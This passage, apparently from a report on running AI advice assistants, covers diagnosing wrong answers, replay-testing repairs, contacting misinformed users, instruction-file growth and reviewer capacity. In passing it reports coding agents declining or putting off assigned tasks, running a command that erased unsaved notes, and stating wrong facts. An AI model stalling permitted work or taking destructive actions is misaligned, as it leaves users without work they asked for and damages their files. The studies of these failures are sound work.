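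A lasting correction has to change something that later conversations use, such as the script, the search or the surrounding software. A user's objection is still a good reason to read the transcript, but users can be wrong too. An operator that automatically copied their corrections into the script would spread their mistakes to other users.

### Diagnosing 2,174 answers at Argonne

Jiang, Keceli and colleagues ran their diagnostic system on 2,174 answers from 1,229 real support conversations. The system applies 28 rules in a fixed order and stops at the first that fits. Rules for failed tools come first, so that an outage does not count as a bad answer. Rules about answer quality come only after the system has found the retrieved passages sufficient, because poor retrieval also makes answers worse and could make the model look responsible. A second AI system then searches the documents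 itself and audits the result, but it can overturn only the seven kinds of rule whose evidence it can check.

An early version could not diagnose 900 of the answers, or 41.4%. After a series of improvements, the number fell to 309, or 14.2%. Most of the gain came from one repair. The early version had failed to decide whether the passages were sufficient for 729 answers, and 684 of those had ended up as "unknown". With a revised test, most of the 684 received a diagnosis:

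| New diagnosis | Answers |
|---|---|
| No failure | 198 |
| Missing knowledge | 150 |
| Retrieval | 147 |
| Still unknown | 106 |
| Instructions | 75 |

The paper describes the drop from 41.4% to 14.2% as a reduction in unattributable failures, but the revised system classified 198 of these answers as healthy. Both percentages are shares of all answers, not just the wrong ones.

A diagnosis can also be wrong, so the team had experts label a separate reference set of 150 answers. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 out of 150 (72% to 82%). The team used 98 of the answers to develop its changes and held back 52. Agreement on those 52 rose from 35 to 40 (77%), but the sample is so small that the 95% interval for the final figure is 64% to 86%. Only one expert labeled about two-thirds of the reference answers. The team also chose the answers to cover different kinds of failure, so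 the 82% does not apply to the full 2,174.

The team accepted only three of the twelve changes it tried. It also edited the diagnostic system's instructions without changing their meaning and ran the edited version twice. The edit changed 9 of 171 diagnoses in the first run and 11 in the second, but only two changed in both runs. An improvement has to be distinguishable from this variation.

### Two repairs tested by replay

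The team then tested whether its diagnoses led to useful repairs by replaying stored questions under three conditions, or arms. The "before" arm used the current system, and the "after" arm changed one thing. The third arm, the unchanged repeat, ran the current system again, generating new answers instead of reusing stored ones.

The first repair dealt with an assistant that asked too many clarifying questions, often when it already had enough information to answer. The team changed the instructions and replayed 288 questions with two models, using the same retrieved passages each time. It also counted the opposite fault, where the assistant answered without asking for a detail that it needed:

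| Model | Result | Before | Unchanged repeat | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Asked a clarifying question | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Failed to ask when it should have | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked a clarifying question | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 | Failed to ask when it should have | 15 | 17 | 24 |

Compared with the unchanged repeat, the repair removed 27 clarifying questions from Claude's answers and 31 from GPT-5.6's. But Claude also failed to ask in 5 more cases, and GPT-5.6 in 7 more. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An unnecessary question wastes a few seconds, but instructions for the wrong supercomputer could waste hours. An operator that counted only clarifying questions would have missed the additional failures to ask.

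Answers also changed on the control questions, which the repair should not have affected. So the researchers cannot tell whether the new instruction worked as intended or whether any edit of that size would have had a similar effect. They say that they need a placebo, an edit with no relevant content, to find out.

The second repair added a missing page about AI coding assistants. The team gave the page directly to the model, bypassing the search. The share of relevant facts used in the answers rose from 0.070 to 0.202. With an unrelated page of the same size, the share was 0.060, so the improvement came from the page's content, not simply from the extra text.

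The team also replayed four questions that the new page answered and 64 that it did not. Completeness, the share of the expected information that an answer contained, came out as follows:

| Model | Questions | Before | Unchanged repeat | With new page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 that the page answered | 0.118 | 0.127 | 0.299 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64 others | 0.437 | 0.447 | 0.411 |
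| GPT-5.6 | 4 that the page answered | 0.098 | 0.089 | 0.173 |
| GPT-5.6 | 64 others | 0.348 | 0.365 | 0.370 |

The page clearly helped on the four questions, but the answers still contained less than a third of the expected information, and four questions is a very small sample. The answers also kept closer to their sources, although that measure is less stable than the researchers suggest. They set aside a separate measure of correctness because it moved by 0.072 when GPT-5.6 was rerun unchanged, and they state that the other measures moved by less than 0.01. In their own table, however, GPT-5.6's score for keeping to its sources fell by 0.082 in the unchanged rerun.

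The team ran both experiments outside the live service. When it wrote its paper, human approvers had not yet merged any knowledge change into the live collection, and the team had not tested repairs for retrieval, model or tool faults. The study is good evidence that diagnosis can guide a repair, but it has no results on whether users then got better answers.

### Why a repair needs an unchanged repeat

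After the prompt repair, Claude's clarifying questions fell by 44, from 145 to 101, but rerunning the system unchanged had already cut them by 17. Without that rerun, the repair would have looked much more effective than it was. With GPT-5.6, the unchanged rerun made almost no difference. An operator can't know in advance which result to expect.

Part of the problem is random variation. In the Argonne experiments, roughly a quarter of individual responses changed even though the system had not. These changes can largely cancel out in the overall rate. In one run, 27 of 188 results changed, but the rate moved by only 1.6 percentage points.

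Regression to the mean makes matters worse when the operator tests a repair on known failures. Some of those questions went wrong by bad luck and will come out right next time whatever the operator does. Suppose the benefits service collects 100 wrong answers. The assistant always gets 60 of these questions wrong, but gets each of the other 40 wrong only one time in five. A repeat with no change will produce about 60 + 40 × 0.2 = 68 wrong answers:

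| Run | Wrong answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original answers, chosen because they were wrong | 100 |
| Unchanged repeat | 68 |
| After repair | 45 |

The repair seems to have fixed 55 answers, but a useless repair would seem to have fixed 32, so the real one should get credit for only 23. The bias is reversed for questions chosen because the assistant got them right, since some answers will be wrong on a second attempt and the repair will seem to have broken them.

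Once it has a fair comparison, the operator should count how many answers the repair fixed and how many it broke, as well as the total. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions for two smaller models and tested the rewritten instructions on new questions. On 49 questions about hearsay law, one rewritten set fixed 8 answers and broke 9. The number of correct answers fell by only one, although more than a third of the results changed.

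A sign test shows whether such a pattern could easily be due to chance. If the edit had no effect, each changed answer would be as likely to improve as to get worse, as *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) explains. With b answers fixed and c broken, the chance of at least b improvements is

P = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, summed over k from b to b + c

For three of Mitra and Mahmud's results, this gives:

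| Test | Fixed | Broken | Chance of at least this many improvements if the edit did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 | 2 | 0.6% |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 23 | about 17% |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 7 | 6 | 50% |

The general-knowledge edit fixed the most answers, but the evidence that it helped is weak.

As with self-checks, breaking a small share of correct answers can cancel out the gains from a repair. *DAAF* (2026) describes a system that traces failures to editable parts and repairs them. On tasks held back for testing, it recovered 62.65% of failures and broke 3.23% of the tasks that had succeeded. At those rates, the benefits service would fix about 313 of its 500 wrong conversations a week and break about 307 of the 9,500 correct ones.

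### Why a repair needs fresh questions

An operator that keeps adjusting an instruction until the system answers the test questions correctly may have fitted the instruction to those questions. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), for example, an automated method tried several sets of instructions on 24 tasks and chose the best, which raised the score from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 fresh tasks, the same instructions raised the score by only 0.079, less than half as much.

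Mitra and Mahmud found a smaller gap. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the questions used to choose the instructions and by 5.2 points on new ones. In a separate check, accuracy reached 95.3% when they deliberately let the test questions guide the rewriting, compared with 73.4% when they withheld those questions. An operator that saw only the higher figure would badly overestimate the assistant's accuracy with real users.

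The benefits service could collect 200 stored questions about carers' earnings, use 100 to develop the repair and keep the other 100 unused until the repair is final. If the repair fails on the second set and the service studies those failures to improve it, the next test needs new questions because these are no longer fresh. Rewording a question is a quick and useful extra check, since *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists poor performance on paraphrases as a symptom of this kind of overfitting.

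The operator can re-run its fixed set of test questions to check that the repair has not made answers on other topics worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including past failures as well as important tasks. The new answers can be worded differently from the old ones, as long as they introduce no new errors.

Individual answers vary, so the results are easier to interpret when similar questions are grouped, an approach that *CASPER* (2026) develops. One housing question that goes from right to wrong may mean nothing. But if the unchanged assistant gets 38 of 40 housing questions right and the repaired one gets 29, the operator should hold the repair back, even if the overall score has improved.

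### People who already had the wrong answer

To find the carers who have already had the wrong answer, the operator first has to establish when the fault began, for example by replaying the question with earlier versions of the script. It then searches the stored transcripts from that date, and the best way to search depends on the cause:

| Cause | How to find the affected conversations |
|---|---|
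| Bad instruction or outdated text | List the conversations in which the search returned the relevant passage |
| Text not retrieved | Run the repaired search on stored questions and list those that now return the passage |
| Missing text | Add the new text, then run the search on stored questions |
| Failed tool | Search the records for the tool's error message |
| Model fault | Search questions and answers by meaning, then have people check the results |

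Suppose the operator has to search the 127,000 conversations from an 89-day fault. A search finds 1,900 about carers' earnings, which take 190 hours to read. To check whether the search missed any cases, reviewers read 400 of the remaining 125,100 conversations at random and find none. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the rate among those remaining conversations could still plausibly be as high as about 0.9%, or nearly 1,200 conversations. A second search using different clues would be a better use of time than reading another few hundred random transcripts.

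Contacting people may be harder than finding their transcripts. An assistant that rejects messages containing phone numbers or email addresses, as GOV.UK Chat does, may have no contact details in its records. The operator can still put a notice in the assistant and on the relevant guidance page, and ask advice organisations to pass it on. A useful notice quotes the wrong statement, gives the correct one and the dates affected, and explains what people need to do and by when. People who read only "We have improved our answers about carers" would not know that they may have lost money.

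Delay can add to the harm. In the invented guidance, a carer can backdate a claim by three months. If she received the wrong answer on the first day of the fault and hears from the operator on day 110, she has already lost about 19 days of payment and loses another with each further day. A carer misinformed last week has lost nothing yet. The operator should therefore contact the people with the oldest conversations first. It can help them claim, ask the benefits authority to accept a late claim because of the wrong advice, and consider compensating them for any remaining loss, as the tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Moffatt.

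Mondaq's commentary explains that an organisation may have a legal duty to investigate a wrong answer, correct it, preserve records or remedy the harm, depending on the circumstances. An operator should therefore check its duties before routine deletion removes the transcripts. Fixing the guidance page may not be enough, since Air Canada was liable for a wrong answer even though its page was correct.

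Some people need more than corrected information, because the message they sent the assistant should have started a formal process. Under the US rule Regulation E, a bank must follow set procedures once it receives a qualifying notice of an error in an electronic transfer. Whether a chatbot message qualifies depends on its content, the channel and the bank's procedures. If it does, the bank may have missed deadlines counted from when the customer wrote. Under Regulation Z, a customer generally has to send written notice of a billing error to a designated address within 60 days of the first statement showing it. A chat message may not count, but a customer could miss the deadline if the chatbot wrongly says it has opened a dispute.

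The operator should also confirm that each person got the remedy. The Argonne team examined 2,211 support tickets and found that 18% of those marked complete had not been resolved. A carer's case should stay open until the authority has decided her claim, not just until the operator has sent her a message.

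## What happens to a script as corrections accumulate

Corrections usually make a script longer, because adding a rule is quicker than finding out whether an existing one caused the error. Suppose the benefits service had responded to the wrong answer about carers by adding "Always mention the earnings limit" without removing the one-sentence instruction. The model would often be unable to follow both. After fifty corrections like this, the rules may cause new errors, and perhaps nobody will remember what each one is for.

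### How instruction files grow

Most of the evidence comes from software development, where many teams publish their scripts. Coding agents, AI systems that write and edit programs, start each session by reading a file of standing instructions, often called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% reported changing such instructions to correct AI errors, most often by adding a prohibition.

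*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed 247,694 instructions through the edit histories of 1,867 software projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded life (+226%), and the median file ended with 39. Maintainers deleted only about 16% of the instructions individually. Another 34% disappeared in wholesale rewrites, which removed at least three-quarters of a file.

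In 52 files, the first rewrite cut the median number of instructions by 73%. The number then rose by 4.8% with each saved set of changes, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite, but from a much smaller base. Ten sets of changes later, the median file was still 61% smaller than before the rewrite.

The older an instruction was, the less likely maintainers were to delete it. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added it. Trial and error is a poor substitute for remembering, because rules overlap. If two rules both make the assistant mention the earnings limit, the error returns only when maintainers remove both. A complete check would have to try every combination of rules, about 550 billion for 39 rules.

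Maintainers also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits this explanation. Another possibility is that older rules survive because people remove the bad ones early. Chakrabarti tested a version of that idea and found that it fitted the data poorly, but the data are observational and cannot establish the cause.

Only 0.9% of the instructions came with a recorded reason. To test whether reasons help, Chakrabarti had a model maintain a set of instructions over 51 rounds, using feedback on failures to work out hidden requirements. Without recorded reasons, the instructions grew to about three times the necessary number. When each rule had a comment explaining why it was there, hidden from the answering model, there were only 1.4% more instructions than necessary. Both versions met 44% of the hidden requirements, so the comments kept the instructions short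 but did not improve the answers. In a separate 15-round test, comments copied from unrelated tasks kept the instructions about as short, which leaves some doubt about how much the reasons themselves contributed.

### Why many rules are hard to follow together

Suppose a model follows each of 20 rules 97% of the time, and its lapses are independent. It follows all 20 in only 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of its answers:

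| Rules that apply to an answer | All followed, at 97% each | All followed, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 54% | 82% |
| 40 | 30% | 67% |
| 80 | 9% | 45% |

To follow all 20 rules in 90% of its answers, the model would have to follow each one about 99.5% of the time.

In practice, lapses are probably not independent. The share of answers that follow every rule could range from 40%, if no two lapses fell in the same answer, to 97%, if lapses always fell in the same answers. The number of rules that apply to an answer also matters more than the number in the script, since a rule about pensions seldom affects an answer to a carer. Some lapses, such as breaking a rule about tone, are not material errors.

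The table assumes that the model follows each rule equally reliably, no matter how many rules there are. Experiments suggest that its reliability falls as rules are added.

### What happens as the number of rules rises

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Five rules appeared in every set, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. The share of essays that followed every rule fell as follows:

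| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably with 40 rules as with 20, about 56% of its essays would have followed every rule (0.75²). Only 24% did, and the other four models also did worse than this calculation predicts. Some of the rules may have been hard to satisfy together, because a short essay has little room for required words. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

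*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) used a more lenient standard, the average share of rules each answer followed. All three models tested followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. With 20 instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. The ranking depended on the task, and GPT-5-mini nearly matched Sonnet on programming questions.

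Part of this fall came from the test's design, because each set of instructions was a random draw from a pool of 22, some of which contradict each other. One instruction requires the answer to be in JSON, a strict data format, and so conflicts with nine others, such as those that require headings. About nine in ten sets of 20 would include the JSON instruction, along with about eight of the nine that conflict with it. An answer in valid JSON could therefore follow at most about 12 of the 20 instructions. GPT-5-mini followed four on average.

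Other conflicts are harder to see by reading the script. Sonnet never managed both when asked for exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions", although the two instructions are compatible. Anand and Chattaraj estimate that about 12% of compatible pairs interfere in this way, but their printed 95% interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, excludes that figure.

A model can make errors when it has many rules to follow, even if the rules do not conflict. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) used rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. At the highest density of words to replace, the limit fell to 18 or 19. These limits do not apply directly to a benefits script, whose rules are much less uniform, but the results suggest that the number of rules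 by itself causes errors.

Kutomanov also cites a study in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A model grading the answers passed 65.7% of them as fully compliant, but a program that checked the same requirements passed only 21.3%. An operator that relies on a model to grade how well its assistant follows the script could therefore miss much of the decline.

### An experiment that found no effect of length

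In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that the length of the instruction file had no detectable effect on whether the agent followed a rule in it. The rule was to begin every function (a named block of code) with a particular comment. The agent never wrote this comment unprompted, so its presence showed that the agent had followed the rule. McMillan varied the file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule around, split the instructions across several files, and in some sessions added an instruction forbidding such comments.

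None of these changes had a detectable effect. For length and contradiction, the data were 10 to 20 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. For position and splitting, the experiment simply failed to find a difference. It had a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of length, so it could have missed a smaller one.

The studies may have reached different results because they measured different things. McMillan tracked one simple rule in files of varying length, whereas Eliav counted answers that followed every rule. In a longer file, the chance of following every rule could fall even if the agent followed each one as reliably as before. The comment also took up only one line and hardly affected anything else the agent had to write, whereas a word limit is harder to meet when the answer must include forty required words.

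McMillan found that compliance fell as the agent wrote more. Each further function in a session was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of including the comment, although the decline was uneven and he noticed the pattern only during the analysis. Compliance also differed by 26 percentage points between two of the coding tasks, far more than between any two file layouts.

For the benefits service, this suggests that a long script is not a problem in itself. Twenty rules about how to word every answer could do much more harm than two hundred lines of reference text about different benefits.

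### Whether seeing a failure leads to a better edit

When an operator adds a rule in response to a failure, the rule may not fix that failure and may cause others. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this with AI systems that edit their own code or instructions.

The first evidence comes from public records of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents revise their own code after failing a task. The system chose the failed task at random, which made it possible to estimate how often an edit would repair that task by chance. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the task that had prompted them, fewer than the 16.4 expected if seeing the failure made no difference. In one series of 58 tasks, a typical edit repaired about 7 and broke about 6. The system's best score still rose over time, but simulations showed that edits that brought no improvement on average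 could produce a similar rise if the system kept building on versions that scored well.

In a controlled experiment, the small model Qwen3-4B revised its own short instructions after seeing one failed question and the correct answer. The feedback helped with that question, which 14 of 27 edits repaired, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But the average score across 180 questions fell by 19 percentage points, because a typical edit repaired about 10 answers and broke about 44. The worst damage came from edits that rewrote a line controlling the length and format of answers. More lenient scoring removed about half of the loss.

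The results were better when the instructions contained planted bad rules, with edits raising the score by 5.4 points on average. In a second experiment, the editing model could not change the format rules, and edits to sound instructions did little harm. Accuracy on new questions rose mainly when there was a bad rule to remove.

However, the editing model did not always identify a bad rule. One planted rule required counts to be written in words, which led to the answer "five" when the answer key required "5". In 6 of 12 cases, the editing model attributed the error to a failure to follow the rule, and two of the revised versions stated the rule more firmly. None of the 12 edits fixed the problem. These results come from small models, but a person who sees only the wrong answer could make the same mistake.

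Even a revision that does everything the feedback asks can break something else. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, studied models revising their answers after feedback, and had another model classify 842 of the revisions:

| What the revision did | Share of revisions |
|---|---|
| Addressed all of the feedback | 44% |
| Addressed some of it | 34% |
| Addressed none of it | 22% |

Many of the revisions in the first group still failed because they broke a requirement the previous version had met. This happened most often in tasks with many requirements. Yen and colleagues studied revised answers, not scripts, but an operator that edits a script faces the same risk across thousands of conversations.

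The content of the feedback also mattered. In one test of specialist knowledge, a model told only that its answer had failed fixed 34% of the unmet requirements, about the same as when it tried again without feedback (37%). It fixed 74% when given a critique written with access to the marking scheme. A reviewer's note that names the missing exception is therefore likely to help whoever edits the script much more than a verdict of "wrong".

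### Six weeks of failures in one collection of files

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* follows what happens to individual corrections after they are made. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi kept job applications, language study and personal administration in one collection of text files and small programs, which three AI agent tools edited every day. Any mistake that could plausibly recur had to lead to a written rule or an automatic check, with a note of the reason.

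The study covers the six weeks from 4 September to 15 October 2026, plus three incidents from outside that period, and records 118 failures. Written rules fixed 23 of them and code fixed 38. In the other 57 cases, somebody only corrected the affected file.

| Kind of failure | Number | Came back | Did not come back | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
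| Fault in the software or the supplier's service | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Conflict between copies or simultaneous edits | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Broken rule | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk to secrets or privacy | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Malformed output or crash | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 14 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 118 | 39 | 8 | 71 |

After a fix, the same kind of failure came back in 39 of the 47 cases with a known outcome. This exaggerates how often fixes failed, because a recurrence counted immediately, while a case counted as "did not come back" only after at least seven days without one. Many fixes were too recent to judge.

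Outdated documentation was the largest group, although 35 of the 48 cases came from two audits on one day. Each new check stopped only the pattern it covered, and a different kind of outdated text appeared within one to nine days. Once a check covered files that had to change together, wrong counts appeared, and then references to programs by their old names. A benefits service would have a similar problem if it checked the amounts in its reference texts but not the deadlines.

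The rules grew quickly too. The main instruction file went from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, so Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check that limited its size. The file shrank, but rules moved into other files, and the total length of all the files kept rising, from 4,921 words at the start to a peak of 17,366. Merging and shortening rules by hand cut the total by 32%, but three weeks later it had grown again by 27%.

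An automatic audit found some outdated text but missed a lot of it. In three runs on files with 47 known outdated statements, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found half of them per run on average, and 64% with the three runs combined. It also found 80% of 20 planted errors, so testing it only on planted errors would have overstated how well it finds outdated text. At least 93% of the problems it reported in each run were real.

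### Five past failures, with and without their fixes

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then recreated the circumstances of five past failures in isolated copies of the files. One copy was as it had been just before the fix, and the other differed only by having the fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task three times in each copy:

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
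| Left old counts in the documentation after adding a component | Check in code | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Put a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Check in code | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ran a command that erased unsaved notes | Check in code | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | No result | No result |

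The old counts were the only error that came back when its fix was absent. When the check was active, it rejected the agent's first attempt and listed the wrong numbers, and the agent corrected them. The third run with the check produced no result because the agent declined the task.

In all six runs of the last scenario, the agent put off the task instead of attempting it. The files came from an earlier date, but the computer's clock showed the current one, so deadlines in the files looked close. The agent therefore followed a separate rule to put off non-essential work before a deadline.

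The paper concludes that rules can remain after the failures they address have stopped, but its evidence is weak. In the cover-letter scenario, both copies kept a written ban on the dash, so the test could not show whether the ban was still needed. In the erased-notes scenario, the agent never tried the dangerous command. Only the reversed-decision scenario removed a written rule and put the agent in the situation the rule was written for. The agent made no mistakes in three attempts without the rule, but an agent with a true failure rate of 63% would get the same result about one time in 20.

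Tests on older models produced a few more failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 greatly overestimated the time in two of three runs without the written rule and two of three with it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a forbidden dash once while the coded check was active, and the check caught it. These results favour code over written rules, but again they come from very few runs. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cites a larger study, *ContextCov*, in which turning written instructions into automatic checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

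Coded checks also had faults. One that blocked dangerous commands also stopped a harmless edit that quoted such a command, and it missed a dangerous command written slightly differently. A program meant to keep copies of the files up to date interfered with agents while they worked.

All of this evidence comes from one person, who designed the system, wrote most of the fixes and chose which failures to replay. The main replay also used different models from the ones that originally failed, so the absence of those failures in the replay does not show that newer versions of the same model had improved. Even the clearest result, three failures out of three without the check and none out of two with it, would occur by chance 10% of the time if the check did nothing.

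### Keeping the script manageable

When the benefits service finds an error, it can first look for a rule to change or remove. In the carer's case, removing the one-sentence limit fixes the cause and makes the script shorter. If a new rule is necessary, the service should record why:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Give each condition together with its exceptions |
| Error it prevents | Told a carer that any earnings rule out the payment |
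| Severity | 2 (material) |
| Added | Date and model version in use |
| Test | Stored questions about carers' earnings |

This record can stay outside the text that the model receives, so it adds nothing to the model's load.

Related rules can often be merged. Separate reminders about the earnings limit, the exception for students and backdating could become the one rule in the table. Anand and Chattaraj had a model group and merge instructions and add notes on which should take priority. For sets of 8 to 20 instructions, the share followed rose by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3 for Gemini, but Sonnet did not improve. Reordering a set of 20 instructions, with no other change, cut the share Sonnet followed from 63% to 50%. A merged script therefore needs a replay test like any other change, even if it seems to mean the same thing.

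The service can move requirements that a program can check, such as amounts and dates, into code, then delete the written instructions for the model to be careful with them. It should test each check on correct answers as well as wrong ones, because a check that blocks correct advice also does damage.

When the model changes, the service can run each rule's stored questions without that rule. If the error does not return, it can provisionally leave the rule out and test the next one on the shortened script, so it doesn't need to test every combination of rules. If two rules prevent the same error, the service will remove the first and keep the second, because the error will return when both are gone. This may not produce the shortest possible script, and several small losses could add up unnoticed, so the service should finish by comparing the shortened script with the original on fresh questions.

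Three runs are too few for such a test. As with transcripts, ruling out an error rate of 5% takes 59 answers without the error, even if reviewers miss nothing. A 5% limit is far too high for an error that could lead to somebody losing their home. The service should keep a rule against such an error, or replace the rule with a coded check or a handover to a person, even if the error has not appeared for months.

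Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran 30 test replays in 10 minutes for about $3.55. But if reviewers have to judge the answers at 6 minutes each, testing one rule takes 5.9 hours, and testing 40 rules after a model change takes 236 hours. The service can reduce this time by starting with the rules that apply to nearly every conversation, since removing one of those leaves the system with fewer rules to follow in the most answers.

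## Matching review capacity to volume

The benefits service spends the same time retesting the script's rules whether the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week or 100,000, but talking to everyone who asks for a person takes ten times as long at the higher volume. An operator needs to know which parts of its review work will grow, and whether its reviewers have time for them, before it expands.

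### Work that grows with volume and work that does not

At an error rate of 3%, a random sample of 400 transcripts has a margin of error of about ±1.64 percentage points when the system handles 10,000 conversations a week, and ±1.67 points when it handles 100,000. The increase in volume barely affects the sample's precision, but it raises the number of conversations with errors from 300 a week to 3,000.

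Suppose that 2% of the benefits assistant's conversations end with a request for a person and each of these takes an adviser 15 minutes. Suppose also that finding, contacting and helping one misinformed claimant takes 30 minutes. The weekly work then looks like this:

| Work | Hours at 10,000 conversations | Hours at 100,000 conversations | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a random sample of 400 | 40 | 40 | The precision required |
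| Read 75 transcripts in each of ten segments | 75 | 75 | The number of segments |
| Read every conversation that mentions eviction | 15 | 150 | Volume |
| Take over escalated conversations | 50 | 500 | Volume |
| Help everyone who got a wrong answer | 150 | 1,500 | Volume and error rate |
| Check every output | 1,000 | 10,000 | Volume |

The segment samples grow with the variety of conversations. If the service adds Polish, reviewers need to read another 75 transcripts a week, which takes 7.5 hours, whether 500 people use the new language or 5,000. Variety often rises with volume, though, because new users ask new kinds of questions.

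If volume grows tenfold, the operator would have to cut the error rate from 3% to 0.3% to keep the number of misinformed people at 300 a week. If volume triples and the error rate halves, the number of errors still rises by 50%.

A fixed sample also becomes less adequate for catching sudden faults as volume grows. With 400 transcripts read a week, about 490 extra wrong answers went out on average before the control chart showed a rise in the error rate from 3% to 6%. At 100,000 conversations a week, the same delay would produce about 4,900. To keep the number near 490, the service would have to read 400 transcripts ten times a week, which takes 400 hours. Reviews after known events take much less time, since ten conversations about a changed earnings limit still take an hour to read.

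### The capacity constraint

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals, writes the condition for meaningful review as

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs people must review in a period, L is the reviewer time each output needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available at that depth. If the benefits service reviews all 10,000 outputs each week, V × L is 10,000 × 0.1 hours, or 1,000 hours. If each reviewer can read attentively for 25 hours a week, the service needs 40 reviewers. If it instead samples 75 transcripts from each of ten segments, V × L is 750 × 0.1 hours, or 75 hours, which three reviewers can cover.

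When the load exceeds capacity, reviewers either leave some outputs unread or read each one less carefully. Either way they catch a smaller share of the errors, and the operator may not notice. Suppose the service tries to check everything, its volume doubles, and the share of errors that reviewers catch falls by half:

| | Before | After volume doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 20,000 |
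| Wrong conversations (3%) | 300 | 600 |
| Share caught | 80% | 40% |
| Caught | 240 | 240 |
| Missed | 60 | 360 |

A manager who sees only the number of errors caught would conclude that nothing had changed. Naito cites evidence of a similar loss of quality among American patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

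Naito includes in L both reading and the institution's response to what the reviewer finds, such as a reasoned rejection. In the benefits service, that response includes writing up the error and referring difficult cases to a specialist. Six minutes per transcript is too low if it omits this work.

### How long a review takes

Published reading times are scarce. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports how long seven graduate students took to check 1,078 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers. The median review took 88 seconds, the mean was 97 seconds, and 5% took longer than 228 seconds. Individual reviewers' medians ranged from 56 to 211 seconds.

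At a mean of 97 seconds each, the benefits service could check 10,000 conversations in about 270 hours rather than 1,000 hours. The mean is the right figure to use because a median understates the total when a few reviews take very long. But there are reasons not to plan on that pace. The reviewers were choosing among prepared verdicts on questions with four fixed options, and a language model had already split each proposed answer into separate claims and compared them with the sources. The team also told reviewers to spend no more than three minutes on an item and to flag it if it needed longer.

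The average also leaves out 187 of the 1,204 recorded reviews, because they lasted more than 300 seconds and Park and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had stepped away. Some of these may have been difficult items. Counting each as 300 seconds of work would raise the mean to about 129 seconds.

Only one person read each item, and the team did not measure how many faults the reviewers missed, so the share they catch at this speed is unknown. An operator can measure that share for its own service by planting known errors among ordinary transcripts and timing the reviewers. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors at six minutes per transcript and 50% at three, halving the reading time would let them catch only 25% more errors per hour.

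### Why reviewers need spare time

A team whose workload exactly equals its capacity will fall further and further behind. Some hours bring more work than others, and time that reviewers spend idle in a quiet hour does not help them in the next busy one. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply queueing theory to this problem. For tasks that arrive at random and a team that handles them one at a time, the average wait before somebody starts on a task is

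wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average task time

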